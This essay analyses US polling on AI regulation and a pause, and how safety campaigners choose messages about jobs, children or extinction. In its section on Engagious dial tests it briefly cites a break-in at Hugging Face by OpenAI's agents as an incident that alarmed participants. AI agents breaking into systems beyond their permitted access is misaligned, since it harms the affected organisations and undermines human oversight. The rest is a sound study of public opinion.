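A union or a church is more likely to campaign for limits on AI if its members already want them, and polls suggest that most Americans do. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar figure, 63%, although 16% of its respondents answered "not sure". That option seems to have attracted people who would otherwise have called the pace about right or too slow, so the share who say "too quickly" depends less on which answers are offered than most poll results about AI do.

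### Slower development and more rules

AP-NORC also asked how important several aims should be in the government's approach to AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults called keeping AI under human control "extremely" or "very" important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. Respondents rated each aim separately, so they did not have to choose between them.

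CBS News found in September 2026 that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not halt it.

In March, 74% of respondents to the Quinnipiac University Poll also said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports even higher support for particular rules: 89% supported independent review of the most powerful systems before companies deploy them, and 80% supported letting the federal government block a risky one.

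Questions like these involve no trade-off, but three other polls made people choose between caution and something else they might want: Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), a Fox News poll described in *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025), and the August 2026 survey by Rutgers University.

| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios | Companies should create AI slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs come later | Companies should develop AI quickly, even if they make mistakes | 77% to 23% |
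| Fox News, in Balara | A careful approach, to manage risks | Rapid progress, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Rutgers University | Strict regulation, because of potential risks | Minimal regulation, to promote innovation | 59% to 25% |

More respondents chose the cautious option each time, but two of the questions made it easy to choose. One was about avoiding mistakes, which hardly anyone would oppose, and the other offered a "careful approach", which even an AI company's chief executive could endorse. Support was lower when Rutgers asked about actual rules.

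### How firm support for a pause is

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank whose 2023 open letter called for a pause in AI development, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. Its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), found that 64% supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until there was proof of its safety, and that 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could support both, and at least 37% did, since the two figures add up to 137%. This overlap helps to reconcile the poll with the one by CBS News.

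The institute has an interest in the result, but the questionnaire was not crudely one-sided. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollster's full report, reproduces the descriptions that respondents read. In one, they read that superhuman AI would far exceed the best human performance at nearly every mental task and might arrive within months of expert-level AI. They also read that supporters expected "enormous benefits" and critics warned of "extreme risks". People who then supported a pause were probably thinking of something much more powerful than today's chatbots.

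The institute's interest shows more clearly in its highlights, which are all about caution. In the full results, 83% of respondents called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, while no more than 64% called any one risk a good reason not to. Outright opposition was also much less common than support for a pause. Only 17% thought nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30% thought so of superhuman AI. Most of the others who wanted caution would accept the technology once it was shown to be safe, though they may disagree about what evidence would be enough.

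This conditional support could fall quickly in a real campaign. If 22% of the pause's supporters changed their minds, support would drop from 64% to just under 50%. Opponents would argue that a pause would delay new medicines, which most people want, and help China. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) from AIPI, an advocacy group that polls on AI policy, similarly summarises the opposing case as the claim that early rules would sacrifice AI's gains and give up strategic ground. President Trump has already cited China in objecting to a slowdown, and many Republicans might follow him if a pause came to a vote.

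Some evidence shows how well support survives counterarguments, though it concerns regulation and not a pause. For the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), University of Maryland researchers gave 1,202 adults a briefing and the best arguments for and against several proposals. Experts from both sides had checked the material. The table gives results for two proposals.

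| Proposal | Found arguments against convincing | Found arguments for convincing | In favour at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests for AI that makes decisions with large effects on people's lives | 59–69% | 77–84% | 79% |
| A treaty banning weapons that fire without human control | 60–64% | 74–81% | 74% |

Many people must have found both sides convincing and still wanted the rule. The treaty is the closer comparison with a pause, because it would require the United States to give up a technology that its enemies might keep. That was one of the opposing arguments, and three-quarters of respondents still supported the treaty.

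The survey could still overstate how well support would hold up in politics. Its respondents came from opt-in panels and heard each side once, with equal prominence, whereas in a real campaign one side may have far more money. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), the briefing also compared preventive rules for decision-making AI with the testing of new drugs, a comparison that favours regulation. A treaty also binds other countries, unlike a pause by the United States alone.

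Pollsters could test this simply and directly by asking everyone about a pause, but telling a random half beforehand that it would delay medical research by two years and that China had not agreed to it. The difference between the two halves would show how much of the 64% depends on a pause having no drawbacks.

### The case for talking about present harms

Many safety campaigners fear extinction most but doubt that they should talk about it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talking about present harms will bring more people into politics. They belong to the safety community and share its fears, so they had no obvious motive to find that its main message fails.

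Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why warnings of an AI catastrophe may fail to persuade people. Reminders of death make people defensive, so they may dismiss a warning that everyone will die. People underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of very rapid AI progress seem unrealistic to them. They also respond best to information they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. These findings come from general psychology, and none of them shows by itself how people react to a warning about AI.

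The more direct evidence is a message test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. Each message appeared about 3.3 times per person, or roughly 3,500 times in all. A message picked as most and least compelling equally often would score around zero.

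Messages about jobs scored highest overall, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Existential risk ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about children were the most consistent, with all three doing about equally well.

This method is good at ranking messages, because people can't call everything compelling. But it measures only relative appeal, so it can't show how many people the top or bottom message would persuade if they saw it alone. With three messages per theme, a single badly written one can also drag down the theme's average, as happened with mental health. Respondents predicted what would move them to sign a petition or contact a representative, and the researchers did not measure whether they did either.

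There are also doubts about jobs, the winning theme. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw the threat to their own as political, and many thought it was up to them to retrain. In an experiment described in UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, people who read about rapid advances in AI expected automation slightly sooner but hardly changed their views on policy. An appeal that named a culprit and a remedy might do better than this news about timing. Still, people who agree that AI threatens jobs do not automatically demand new laws.

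Messages about children may be easier to turn into political action. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing fits their argument, but searches are better evidence of curiosity than of support for a law.

Warnings of mass death did help to mobilise people against nuclear weapons, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that nuclear war was never as abstract as the threat from AI, since people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of other cities. If they are right, warnings about AI should work better once people have a real incident to think of.

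### What extinction warnings do

The best randomised evidence shows that extinction warnings can change what people believe. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Randomly assigned groups read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, read about its present harms or its benefits, or, as a control, read nothing.

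Reading about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe. Ratings rose by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 6–7% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was proportionally smaller and could have been due to chance after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

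Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that talk of extinction distracts people from harms AI already causes, as some critics of the safety community think it does. Even after reading about catastrophe, people still rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe. Campaigners can therefore mention extinction without making people care less about jobs or false information, at least in the short term.

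The result undermines the strongest version of Trippenbach's argument, that much of the public may be unable to engage with the idea. It does not contradict the ranking of messages, because a warning can slightly raise belief in a risk and still be a poor way to get people to act. Hoes and Gilardi also measured support for a petition on responsible AI, but their article reports only the effects on beliefs.

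Opinions can change much more when people spend an evening on the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an event at Harvard University about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or something comparably severe rose from 50% to 70%. Among newcomers to the topic, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it, while 20% of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

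The participants had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more. There was no comparison group, and some may have given the answer they thought the organisers wanted. The share who called the risk a global priority rose only from 93% to 96%, a difference of two or three people. The event shows that a long discussion can change newcomers' minds, but a campaign can rarely get the general public to take part in one.

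### Leading up to catastrophe

Campaigners can combine more than one theme. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Engagious, describes messaging that starts with familiar complaints about AI and builds up to catastrophe. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences they like. Engagious ran two rounds in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

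The script that worked best had four steps:

1. Present problems, such as lost jobs, data centres, harm to children and loss of privacy.
2. An emerging problem, the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.
3. Future dangers, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or to control others, or AI itself threatens humanity.
4. Specific remedies, including government tests, compulsory reports of incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies.

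The first-round script left out the second step and instead supported its claims about catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified, and people no longer saw the script's later warnings as scaremongering.

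This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, since the break-in gave people a concrete case. But Engagious made other changes to the script between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and it replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is "dehumanizing". There had also been several weeks of news in the meantime. Any of these could have contributed to the better reception.

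Engagious does not give the number of participants, but focus groups are small and rarely random samples. Participants also hear one another's reactions, so one person's horror can influence the rest. The tests can suggest which script is worth trying, but they cannot show what share of the public it would persuade, whether the effect would last, or whether anyone would act on it.

The opposing script that Engagious tested was weak because participants didn't believe its promises of longer lives and abundant food. A professional campaign against regulation would probably focus on China instead. Some conservative men themselves raised the worry that American rules would not restrain China, and most of these men wanted a binding international agreement. This suggests that an internationally coordinated slowdown would be easier to defend than a pause by America alone.

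In the first round, participants supported the proposed remedies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives also preferred specific measures to "more regulation". If larger studies confirm these results, campaigners who want government tests of AI systems may not need to convince the public that AI could end humanity. They would still need to make that case for measures that make sense only if the danger is extreme, such as a long pause.

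### Who is believed

Bryson Gillette asked people whom they would trust most for guidance on AI safety. They chose university researchers and international bodies first, followed by researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. They trusted AI companies and their leaders much less. This ranking suits the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, but it also fits the low trust in AI companies that independent pollsters have found.

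One in five trusted nobody. The share was higher among conservatives (29%), Republican women (31%) and people who had never used AI (35%). It was also 30% among people who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects, so many of those most worried about AI would distrust anyone who offered to explain it.

Politicians are poor messengers for a different reason, which is that a warning from either party would face a large sceptical audience. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted Democrats more and 21% trusted Republicans more. Only 31% approved of Trump's handling of AI.

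Campaigners often quote warnings from AI executives because the executives profit from AI and so seem to be speaking against their own interests. The first round of dial tests suggests that this works with some liberals but not with conservatives, who may have suspected another motive. The account of the Hugging Face break-in depended less on people trusting the messenger, because it described something that had happened.

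No published experiment appears to have tested whether links to AI companies or wealthy donors make people trust a safety researcher less. The polls give some reason to expect this, because people rate independent researchers above company ones. But a link to a company might not bother the 15% of Bryson Gillette's respondents who knew least about AI, since they trusted company executives and engineers as much as researchers at non-profits. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same warning from the same professor, and telling a random third that an AI company funds her work and another third that a technology billionaire does.

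Campaigners who choose messages by how well they test risk losing public trust. *How anti-AI propaganda hurts the public*, published by the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a British group's finding that warnings about extinction had largely failed, while warnings about job losses and harm to children moved people to act. It takes this as a sign that opponents of AI will now flood the public with whichever warnings work. Campaigners who talk about children in public and extinction in private are easier to accuse of deception than those who say openly that both matter.

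### From opinion to action

A message can change what people think, make them think about AI more often, or get them to do something, but achieving one of these does not guarantee the others. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that he feared self-driving trucks would take his job and that people relate to the *Terminator* films. He added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." A campaign would not need to change his opinion of AI, but it would still need to give him a reason to act on it.

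The studies measured opinion almost exclusively.

| Study | What it measured | Random comparison with people who did not get the message | Measured salience or conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Beliefs about AI's risks and benefits | Yes | No results reported |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Which message people find most compelling | No | No |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Estimates of risk before and after an event | No | No |
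| Engagious | Reactions to a script | No | No |

Opinion may be the least useful of the three to work on, because it is already favourable. Suppose that a congressional district has 500,000 voters, 80% of them support safety tests, and one supporter in 1,000 phones the representative. The representative would get 400 calls. Raising support to 85% would add 25 calls, while getting two supporters in 1,000 to phone instead of one would add 400.

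It is harder to judge from polls how much people think about AI. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 77% of voters called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, but very few Americans name AI when pollsters ask an open question about the country's problems. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that officials and lobbyists decide an issue when the public pays little attention to it. They want campaigners to link AI to subjects people already think about, such as work and family.

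They also advise against aiming at the average voter. From surveys of about 10,000 people in five countries, they identified groups that were both worried about AI and unusually likely to take part in politics. One group, the "Tech-Positive Urbanites", consists of educated people who follow the news, use AI heavily and join protests more often than most. A campaign that treated every AI user as an opponent could drive away some of the people most likely to help it.

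A safety group with a large mailing list could run the missing experiment by randomly assigning subscribers to receive a message about jobs, children, extinction or the whole sequence from present problems to catastrophe. Each message would include a link for writing to the subscriber's representative, and the group would count the letters each one produced. Subscribers are the people a campaign most often asks to act, though they are not typical of the public.
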